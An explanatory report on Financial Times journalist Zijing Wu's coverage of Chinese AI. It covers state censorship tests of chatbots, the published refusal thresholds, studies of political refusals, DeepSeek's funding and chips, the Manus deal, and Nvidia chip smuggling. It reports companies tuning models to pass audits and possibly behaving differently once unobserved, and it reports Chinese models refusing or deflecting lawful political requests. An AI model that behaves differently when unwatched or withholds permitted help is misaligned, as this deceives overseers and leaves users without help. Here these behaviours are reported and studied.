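# Zijing Wu and the Financial Times's reporting on Chinese AI companies, censorship tests and chips

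## Zijing Wu's career and the 2024 tests of AI models for socialist values

Zijing Wu heads the Hong Kong bureau of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, and covers Asian technology. Since early 2025 she has written about Chinese artificial intelligence companies, the American chips they use, and Beijing's effort to move them to chips made in China. Washington limits which chips these companies can buy, and Beijing regulates what their models may tell the public. Officials and companies disclose little, so newspaper reports based on unnamed insiders often appear well before any document that could confirm them.

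Roush (2025), in *Financial Times hires Wu to cover Asia tech*, announced Wu's appointment on 8 February 2025 and reported that she had spent six years as a journalist at Bloomberg News in London and Hong Kong, then a decade at Meridian Capital as an investment manager and investment director. She has a bachelor's degree from Fudan University in Shanghai and a master's from City University London. According to her profile at The Marketing Society, a professional network, she covered deals and billionaires for Bloomberg and later invested in Chinese start-ups. She had therefore worked among the founders and investors she now writes about, which presumably helps with sources. Her published work is news reporting, not advocacy, and she contributes to arguments about Chinese AI through the facts she and her colleagues have uncovered.

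### Chips, training and export controls

Her chip stories depend on the distinction between training and inference. Training is the computation by which a model learns from data. A developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch, which for a large model can occupy thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is the computation by which the trained model produces answers. Each answer takes little computation, but every question from every user requires more. Training benefits from fast arithmetic and fast links between chips, while inference depends more on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

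Nvidia, a Californian company, makes the chips that most developers want for both jobs. It designed the weaker H20 to comply with American export rules and sold it to China. The H20 has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of the H100, Nvidia's standard chip of the same generation, but slightly faster memory, so it is much more useful for inference than for training. The H200, from the same generation, has the H100's full arithmetic speed. The B200 is from the newer Blackwell generation, and US rules ban its sale to China. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative, and Huawei relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, to make them.

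The US Commerce Department began to restrict these sales on 7 October 2022, when it required a licence for any chip that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The rule covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with versions that had the same arithmetic speed but slower links, and on 17 October 2023 the department rewrote the rule so that slowing the links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then made the H20, which had slower arithmetic. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence for it too, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. On 8 December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 applications case by case. By then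 US approval alone did not ensure sales, because China's internet regulator had told companies in 2025 not to buy certain Nvidia chips.

### The FT's report of July 2024

That regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also reviews AI models before their public release. Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu described the review in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, which the FT published on 17 July 2024, about seven months before it hired Wu. McMorrow and Hu (2024) reported from Beijing that the CAC had forced large technology companies and start-ups to submit their models for testing, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Alibaba; and the start-ups Moonshot and 01.AI. The test was meant to ensure that the models "embody core socialist values", which the Communist Party sets out in an official list.

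Officials from the CAC's local offices asked each model a long series of questions in batches, many of them about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping, and also reviewed its training data and other safety processes. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the reporters that a special team came to the office and carried out the audit in the conference room. The company failed its first attempt without a clear explanation. Its staff asked peers at other firms, did "a bit of guessing and adjusting", and passed the second time. The process took months.

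To prepare, companies first removed problematic material from the training data and built a database of sensitive keywords, which they were supposed to update every week. Engineers found this filtering hard, partly because their models have to learn from a large amount of English-language text that no Chinese censor has cleaned. The underlying model at one Beijing start-up was "very, very uninhibited", according to an employee, which made the later filters more important. One such filter checks the answer after the model has written it. Huan Li, a chatbot developer, said companies use a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories much as an email spam filter does, and replace any answer that falls in a sensitive category. The reporters saw something like this when they asked 01.AI's Yi-large about human rights and Xi. It gave a nuanced answer that mentioned critics of his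 policies, but an apology soon replaced it.

To stop companies from having their models decline all political questions, the CAC limited how many questions a model could decline, staff at firms that help companies through the review told the reporters. McMorrow and Hu reported a limit of 5 per cent of the questions put to the model, citing standards published that February. A Shanghai developer doubted that companies kept to the limit outside the test, saying "once they go live, no one is watching." Some companies had therefore banned every topic related to Xi, and Moonshot's chatbot Kimi rejected most questions about him. ByteDance's Doubao, by contrast, gave the FT a long list of Xi's accomplishments and called him "undoubtedly a great leader". A research laboratory at Fudan University had scored ByteDance's model at 66.4 per cent for "safety compliance" on difficult questions about core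 socialist values, compared with 7.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The article's evidence varies in strength. Anyone with access to the chatbots in July 2024 could have repeated the reporters' tests. The accounts of the conference-room audit and the months of guesswork come from anonymous sources, and the CAC and the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The Chinese government had already published much of the rest.

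### What the official rules require

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers of generative AI services to uphold core socialist values and bars, among other things, content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain where their training data came from, which fits the data check in the FT's account. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. The Measures do not include question banks or pass marks. They apply only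 to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory that uses its model only internally.

Those came on 29 February 2024, in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and the document, numbered TC260-003, is the February guidance the FT referred to. It lists 31 safety risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the rest concern commercial misconduct and individuals' rights.

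A company has to assemble the following:

| Material | Minimum size | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | none given | people check at least 4,000 random items; software checks at least 10% of the data | 96% clean by hand, 98% clean by software |
| Sensitive keywords | 10,000 | used to filter and check content | none |
| Questions that test generated content | 2,000 | at least 1,000 random questions for each method of checking | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
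| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | at least 300 random questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | at least 300 random questions | at most 5% refused |

The bottom two rows correct the FT's wording. The 5 per cent ceiling on refusals applies only to questions that a model ought to answer, and the model must refuse nearly all the questions in a separate set. In Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, Victor Mair took the ceiling from the FT and joked that he could defeat the system by asking one difficult political question after another. Under the actual rule, a model can decline many such questions and still pass.

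A hypothetical chatbot could pass the refusal test and then fail it because its developer blocked too many questions. Assessors draw 300 questions from the set it should refuse, and it must decline at least 285. They draw another 300 from the set it should answer, which covers such things as Chinese geography, customs, history and the political system, and it may decline at most 15. The chatbot declines 290 questions (96.7 per cent) in the first set and 12 (4 per cent) in the second, so it passes, despite declining 302 of the 600 questions. Its developer then gets nervous and blocks every question that mentions Xi. Refusals in the first set rise to 298, but the block also catches 12 more questions about the political system that the chatbot should answer. The chatbot now fails because it declines 24 questions in the second set, or 8 per cent.

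The ceiling also seems to close a loophole in the test of generated content. An answer passes that test if it contains none of the 31 risks, and a polite refusal presumably contains none, so a model that refused everything could score close to 100 per cent. Most of the guessing in Hangzhou may have been about how to answer the awkward questions that a model has to answer, which the ceiling does not specify.

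The TC260 document describes an assessment that a company carries out itself or commissions from an outside firm, with at least three responsible people signing the report. Regulators may use the document as a reference for their own judgement, but it does not mention officials bringing their own questions, as the FT reported. Officials also seem to have required more questions than the document does. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report from the same month that the regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. Those figures are ten or more times the published minimums. If both newspapers were right, a company that met the written standard exactly could still have fallen well short of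 what officials wanted.

### The review since November 2025

A full national standard followed the technical document TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same question bank sizes and pass marks, but the banks must now cover every language and medium, such as images or audio, that a service offers. The 90 per cent mark for generated content is a requirement in the main text. The question banks and refusal thresholds have moved to an appendix of reference methods, which makes them slightly less binding on paper. The drafting organisations include companies that have to take the tests, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and 01.AI.

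A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China therefore filters its training data, builds the keyword list and the question banks, tests the model or pays someone to test it, and files the results with the CAC before release. After an important update, it must reassess the model. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, described the November change as formalising rules that Beijing had already been working out with the companies, including an ideological test before a chatbot goes public. By that month, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

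Enforcement continues after a model's release, contrary to what the Shanghai developer thought in 2024. Woo reported that during a three-month campaign, the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful. It is harder to know how strictly they apply the finer points of the standard. In its introduction to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

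### How much Chinese models refuse

Nobody outside the process has published the CAC's test results, but researchers can put questions to the same models. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models for *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations, and counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

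In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Some of the other replies were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models.

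Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of government rules from other explanations. If training data from the censored Chinese internet were the whole cause of the refusals, a model should behave very differently in English and Chinese. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the difference between Chinese and foreign models mostly disappeared, which is evidence against the Chinese models simply being less capable. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the four, was also the only one tested in a version that predated the 2023 Measures. This suggests that the rules had an effect, but ChatGLM came out of a university and may have been more open for that reason. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved cause, and most of their models date from 2023.

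The researchers' percentages are not equivalent to scores on the CAC's test, because the 145 questions mix topics a model would have to refuse with others it would have to answer. The researchers also reached the models through a programming interface, which may bypass some of the filters in a consumer app.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a more tightly controlled design. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government, for 216 prompts in all. In English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 per cent of the requests about China, 24 per cent of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about the fictional place. Kimi,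 for example, wrote a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined the Chinese version of the request and pointed the user to official channels.

The models refused 60 per cent of requests to organise people and 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise in support of the government. Such a model could plausibly pass the official test, because the questions it must answer cover China's culture, history and system, and don't include help with a petition. The gap between domestic and foreign requests was much smaller in Chinese, partly because the models more often deflected without openly refusing. They did this in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, so counting only refusals understates how often they withhold help.

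The four American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused some requests, including 23 per cent of those about China but none of those about the foreign country. Fortune (2026) reported that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that American models sometimes behaved as though the speech restrictions of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere.

Woo reported that much of the censorship in Chinese models disappeared when American researchers downloaded them and ran them on their own computers, which suggests that companies add most of it in filters around the finished model. Some of it does seem to be in the models themselves, and a foreign developer who builds on one of them would inherit that part.

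## Reporting on DeepSeek and Manus, 2025 to 2026

Chinese model makers fought a price war before Wu joined the FT. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a model called V2. It charged developers 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and 2 yuan per million it wrote. Within days ByteDance offered a model at 0.8 yuan per million, which it advertised as 99.3 per cent below the usual industry price. Alibaba cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. DeepSeek could start a price war with much larger companies partly because V2 used only about a tenth of its internal numbers, or parameters, for each token.

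### Research before revenue

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. R1 performed about as well as American rivals at a reported fraction of the cost, and Nvidia lost $589bn of market value in a day. On 13 March the FT reported that DeepSeek's billionaire founder, Liang Wenfeng, had little interest in turning the attention into sales. Two people told the FT that revenue had covered the company's ongoing costs for the first time in February, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek to focus on research over revenue in contrast to Silicon Valley* (2025). DeepSeek had about 160 employees and put most of its resources into new models and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with human-like cognitive abilities. "They clearly are not interested in scaling up right now," an industry insider told the FT, as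 quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up*.

Liang was also ignoring offers of investment from Chinese technology companies, venture capitalists and state funds. Alibaba and Tencent, which had more mature cloud services, were winning business customers. According to Techzine's summary, *DeepSeek prioritizes research over revenue*, about half of Tencent's cloud customers had tested DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and run. Insiders thought DeepSeek might eventually need partners to get advanced chips, and might have to accept state money to keep its political support.

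The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) had made the same central claim about DeepSeek's priorities two weeks before the FT, though it drew partly on other media and so is not fully independent. The FT's claim about costs is harder to accept as it stands. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in August 2026 that DeepSeek had earned about 475mn yuan ($70.7mn) in the first seven months of that year, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That implies about $7mn for 2025, or some $600,000 in an average month, which would hardly cover the salaries of 160 AI researchers, let alone the cost of their chips. Unless February 2025 was far better than the rest of the year, the FT's sources must have had a narrow set of costs in mind, perhaps only the cost of answering customers' questions.

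### Outside money and Liang's remarks

Liang refused outside money for about another year. In April 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek was trying to raise money for the first time, at a valuation of more than $10bn. Within days, Fortune noted, both The Information and the FT were reporting talks with Tencent and Alibaba at a valuation of $20bn. According to an article by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek was raising money partly because it needed to train larger models and keep its researchers, several of whom had left for Tencent, ByteDance and other rivals. Liang had reportedly turned down one large company that wanted a 20 per cent stake. The Information later added that Mythos, the powerful model Anthropic had announced that spring, had alarmed DeepSeek.

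The first round closed in June 2026 at more than 50bn yuan ($7.4bn) and valued the company at over $50bn. Liang contributed about 20bn yuan, Tencent about 10bn and companies linked to the battery maker CATL about 5bn, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a Hangzhou news report on the two rounds. Nearly all the investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights. The exception was a national AI investment fund, which contributed about 980mn yuan. DeepSeek had accepted state money, as the insiders had expected in March 2025, but Liang kept control of its strategy.

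Liang began a second funding round within weeks and paused it in July. Writing for Bloomberg, Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, attributed the pause partly to his frustration over online posts about what he had told investors during the first round. The posts concerned a transcript of a meeting, reportedly in May, at which he was said to have discussed DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States. DeepSeek has not authenticated the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it. Liang's frustration is only weak evidence that the posts were accurate, since a fabricated transcript could have frustrated him just as much.

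Reports of other investor meetings provide better evidence on the FT's main claim. Bloomberg reported that senior managers had told potential investors they would prioritise groundbreaking research over short-term commercialisation, and that Liang had promised in at least one meeting to keep releasing open models. DeepSeek was thus still describing its strategy much as the FT had sixteen months earlier, although by then it also had an incentive to present slow sales as a choice. There were some signs that it was becoming more commercial. 36Kr reported that DeepSeek's recruiters had visited Peking University dormitories to find students of Chinese for a marketing unit.

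DeepSeek's sales grew in 2026, but the reported figures are hard to reconcile. In July The Information put its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $400mn to nearly $500mn. That is between $33mn and $42mn a month, so about two months at that rate would produce the $70.7mn that DeepSeek earned in the first seven months of the year. Either sales rose sharply at the start of the summer or the annualised figure was based on a few unusually strong weeks. DeepSeek still made a net loss over the seven months.

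The second round resumed and grew. DeepSeek had first sought 50bn yuan and then about 100bn, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The reported total was 105.5bn yuan, at a valuation of 615.5bn yuan (more than $90bn). DeepSeek had published no details by 20 November, but company records support the figures. They list 31 new partners in the vehicle that holds the investors' shares, including Tencent, CATL and the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom. These investors have no votes either. The records put the vehicle's stake in DeepSeek at 17.3 per cent, close to the 17.1 per cent that the reported figures imply if the valuation includes the new money.

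### The delayed R2 model

According to the March 2025 article, DeepSeek was also working on two models, R2 and V4, for release in May or sooner, but neither appeared by then. Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu (2025) gave an explanation in the FT on 14 August, in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*. Three people familiar with the matter told them that, after R1 came out, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The company ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train R2 on them, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference.

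Two people said Huawei had sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office. Even with the team there, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Ascend chips. At the time of the article, the two companies were still trying to make R2 work on the chips for inference. Liang had said internally that he was dissatisfied with R2's progress and wanted more time to build a model that would keep DeepSeek ahead.

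Well-placed people agreed that training on Ascend had failed, but only one person said the chip problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed its May launch date. Another said that data labelling, in which people sort or mark up examples for the model to learn from, had also taken longer than expected. DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to the FT's request for comment.

Training strains chips more than inference does. At each step, each chip processes part of a batch of text. The system compares the model's predictions with the real text, then works backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change. The chips must combine their results before any can start the next step, so one slow chip, or a slow link between chips, delays them all. Working backwards roughly triples the arithmetic per token compared with inference. The chips must also store the proposed changes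 and running averages of earlier ones, which can take several times as much memory as the parameters. The system repeats this cycle many thousands of times, and an early numerical fault can spoil everything after it.

Chip failures are a further problem in training. If a chip fails on average once every three years, or about every 26,000 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have a failure about every 2.6 hours, and each failure may force the run to stop and restart from its last saved copy. In inference, a much smaller group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and answer questions independently of other groups, so a failure interrupts only some conversations.

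Industry insiders told the FT that Chinese chips suffered from poor stability, slower links between chips and inferior software. All three problems do more damage in training than in inference. Software matters more in training because engineers need a fast, correct backward version of every operation in the model, which inference does not use. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley who follows Huawei's AI work, told Olcott and Wu that the company was having "growing pains" and would probably make Ascend suitable for training eventually.

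Eight months after the article, 36Kr reported that DeepSeek had suffered a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. An insider told 36Kr that the company was struggling at the time to adapt to different chips. 36Kr linked V4's delay both to the move from Nvidia to Ascend and to disagreements inside DeepSeek, where Liang made demands that his staff found hard to reconcile. The report makes it unlikely that the FT's sources invented the failed training, though it doesn't establish how much of the delay was Huawei's fault.

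### V4 and its training chips

The FT's predictions about V4 were less accurate. According to TechNode (2026), the FT reported at the start of March 2026 that DeepSeek planned to release the model that week and that it would generate text, images and video. V4 came out on 24 April and was only a language model. 36Kr reported that DeepSeek had postponed the training for images and video because it was short of computing power and cash, so the FT's sources may have described a real plan that DeepSeek later gave up. The sources were right that DeepSeek had worked with Chinese chipmakers to adapt the model. Reuters also emphasised the collaboration with Huawei in *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026), and contrasted it with DeepSeek's earlier reliance on Nvidia.

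The adaptation mainly concerned inference. Developers usually write the lowest layer of a model's software in CUDA, Nvidia's system, which ties the software to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek wrote part of this layer for V4 in TileLang, a language whose code engineers can translate for different makers' chips. It also adopted an open format that stores numbers in only four bits, and it had run one of the model's most important routines on Ascend. Huawei confirmed on the day of the release that its Ascend clusters would support V4. DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing power limited its service for V4-Pro, the larger version, and that it expected to cut prices once Huawei shipped more of its new Ascend 950 systems later in the year.

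DeepSeek said much less about how it had trained V4. In the technical report for V3, the model from which it developed R1, DeepSeek wrote that it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It did not name the training chips in the V4 report. Chris McGuire pointed out the omission in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* and wrote that US government officials had asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the council, called this likely in the same article. DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to the assertion.

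The claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips of some kind is fairly well supported. ChinaTalk concluded that it did, which fits both Olcott and Wu's account of R2 and the unauthenticated transcript. The claim that the chips were smuggled Blackwells rests on the word of officials, and neither McGuire nor Horowitz adds evidence for it. It is plausible, since smugglers do get banned chips into China, but ChinaTalk wrote that DeepSeek had been stuck with chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800. Both Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950 support the four-bit format, so the format doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used. The omission of the chips from the technical report doesn't settle the question either, because a company would have reason to leave out smuggled chips, or legal American ones if officials were urging it to use Huawei's.

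### Manus and Meta

Beijing reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to change its chips, and it reversed a foreign takeover of Manus, another start-up that became famous in early 2025. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022, launched the agent in March 2025 and won investment from Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer. In December Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for about $2bn, and close the start-up's operations in China.

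Singapore offered a way around US and Chinese restrictions. US rules largely bar American investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury had reportedly examined Benchmark's stake in Manus. Gordon (2026) explained in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that a Singaporean company might also find it easier to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Chinese officials soon said they would review the sale to Meta, because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

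On 25 March 2026 the FT reported that Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cited the FT's three sources, who said that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, had summoned the two men from Singapore to Beijing that month. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them to stay in the country.

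Another FT article reported that the National Security Commission, which Xi Jinping leads, had called the sale a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base, according to the opening passage in OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal*. The commission reached this view shortly after Meta's announcement, and the NDRC, the commerce ministry and the antitrust regulator joined the review. Some officials worried that harsh measures would frighten the technology industry. Meta said the transaction complied fully with the law and that it expected an appropriate resolution.

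The word "conspiratorial" came second-hand, from two people who had learned of the commission's assessment later. The government's only public explanation was a single line on 27 April, in which the NDRC announced that it was prohibiting the purchase and requiring the parties to unwind it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the move unexpected, although the FT had reported a month earlier that the founders could not leave. The order confirmed that officials were as hostile to the sale as the FT had described, but not that Xi's commission had directed the response.

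It was unclear at first how to undo the sale, since Manus's staff had already joined Meta and its investors had been paid. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*), while the founders looked for $1bn towards a buyback. Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early backers, including Tencent, planned to pay $2bn for the company. In August, Manus said it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the period since 29 December. By September, its original team was back in charge.

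On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500mn at a valuation of $4bn, twice the price Meta had paid. The Chinese private equity firm Boyu and the investment firm IDG led the round. A person close to the transaction told Lianhe Zaobao (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026) that the early investors had bought Manus back from Meta, that Chinese capital now dominated its ownership, and that all the money in the new round was additional. The authorities had lifted the exit bans on both founders, and Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore.

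Manus is hiring in Beijing and preparing a product for the Chinese market. However, Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reported on 3 December that the company still had more than 100 employees in Singapore, where it runs its overseas business, and remained in Japan and San Francisco.

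## The July 2025 investigation of smuggled Nvidia chips

Chinese companies that stayed in China, unlike Manus, could still buy Nvidia's best chips on a black market. Zijing Wu and Eleanor Olcott described this market in the FT on 24 July 2025 and estimated that more than $1bn of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. Buyers most wanted the B200, which American companies were using to train their leading models.

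### The evidence

Wu and Olcott drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. They also visited registered offices and looked at sellers' advertisements on social media. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) noted that the $1bn estimate came from the contracts. The estimate could be too low, because the reporters are unlikely to have seen every contract, or too high, if some sellers promised chips they never delivered. Singh (2025) wrote in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* that Reuters could not independently verify the report.

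The FT also had pictures of boxed equipment, marked with Supermicro and Asus logos, that sellers were advertising online. Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The pictures are better evidence than a dealer's claims, though a logo on a box doesn't prove which chips are inside.

Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's GB200 “AI Servers” Are Reportedly Being Smuggled Into China* that some sellers also offered the GB200, but the FT could not confirm that any had reached China. The largest GB200 systems join 72 Blackwell chips in one liquid-cooled cabinet. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that such systems weighed two tons and could not end up in China.

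### From the H20 restriction to the buyer

In April 2025, Chinese companies lost legal access to the H20, the best Nvidia chip they had been allowed to import. The next month, several distributors began selling B200s to suppliers of data centres that served Chinese AI groups. Sellers in the provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui also dealt in the older H100 and H200.

One of the main sellers was an Anhui company called Gate of the Era. It started in February 2025, two months before the H20 restriction, and obtained at least two bulk shipments of B200 racks, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*. The FT estimated its sales, directly and through other dealers, at almost $400mn.

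These racks were about the size of a large suitcase and held eight B200s, plus the other components and software needed to plug them into an existing data centre. (Engineers would usually call this a server and use "rack" for the cabinet that holds several.) In mid-May a rack cost more than 4mn yuan, or about $560,000. By July the price had fallen to between 3mn and 3.5mn yuan, which Lee and Li converted to $420,000 to $490,000 in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. That was still about 50 per cent above the American price, which implies a mark-up of roughly $140,000 to $160,000 a rack, before shipping, taxes and middlemen.

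The falling price suggests that supply was catching up with demand. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was no shortage. Dealers advertised on the social network Xiaohongshu and on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. They let customers test the equipment before collecting it.

Dealers could sell the chips openly because China allowed the trade. A Chinese company could import and resell restricted Nvidia chips as long as it cleared customs and paid its taxes. American rules, however, require a licence to send the chips to China, even from a third country. A trader who shipped a rack from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a licence therefore broke US law, even though Chinese law let a dealer in Shenzhen resell it.

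The racks usually passed through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, especially Malaysia and Thailand. Distributors told the FT that even if Washington closed those routes, they already had others through European countries with looser restrictions.

Most buyers were independent data centre operators, smaller Chinese companies and organisations already on US blacklists. China's largest technology companies mostly avoided buying smuggled chips, since illicit hardware could endanger their business abroad. They could still have used the chips by renting computing power from operators that owned them. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Alibaba was suspected of being one of several end customers in a large smuggling case. Both this and the officials' claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled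 chips are suspicions.

### How many chips $1bn buys

At about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, $1bn would buy 1,800 racks at 4mn yuan each or 2,400 at 3mn, containing about 14,000 to 19,000 B200s. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because the $1bn also included H100s and H200s. Notebookcheck mistakenly treated the whole sum as B200s.

To account for the mixture of chips, *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the computing research group Epoch AI, assumed that 55 per cent were B200s. It estimated that the $1bn worth of chips amounted to about 24,000. Together they had the computing power of about 44,000 H100s, since Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

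By mid-2025 Colossus, the Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, held about 200,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and H200s. Three months of the trade the FT documented would have supplied roughly a fifth of that computing power. That would be enough to train a serious model, so Zuhair was too dismissive in calling the volume negligible beside the biggest clusters. But the chips went to many buyers, and a developer can't easily train one model on racks spread across different owners' buildings.

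### Nvidia's reply and the return of the H20

Nvidia told the FT that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. It called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it provides service and support only for authorised products. Two months earlier, Nvidia had called Anthropic's warning about smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars "tall tales". Supermicro and Asus said they didn't know how their products had reached the black market. The FT did not suggest otherwise, and it found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in or knew of the sales.

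Nvidia's point about support is reasonable, but buyers were paying a 50 per cent premium anyway, and Lee and Li wrote that some vendors offered their own after-sales support. Nvidia's denial of any diversion looks less credible now. Within three months, a Houston businessman had pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. By October 2026, US officials had reportedly found gaps in how Nvidia checked its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

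Black-market sales of B200s fell after Washington said in mid-July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again. Resellers told the FT that customers were considering the legal chip instead. Switching makes sense for inference but less for training. The reported drop also covers only about a week, and some distributors were already advertising the B200's successor, the B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Beijing soon discouraged purchases of the H20, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market then recovered.

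### Whether smuggling defeats the controls

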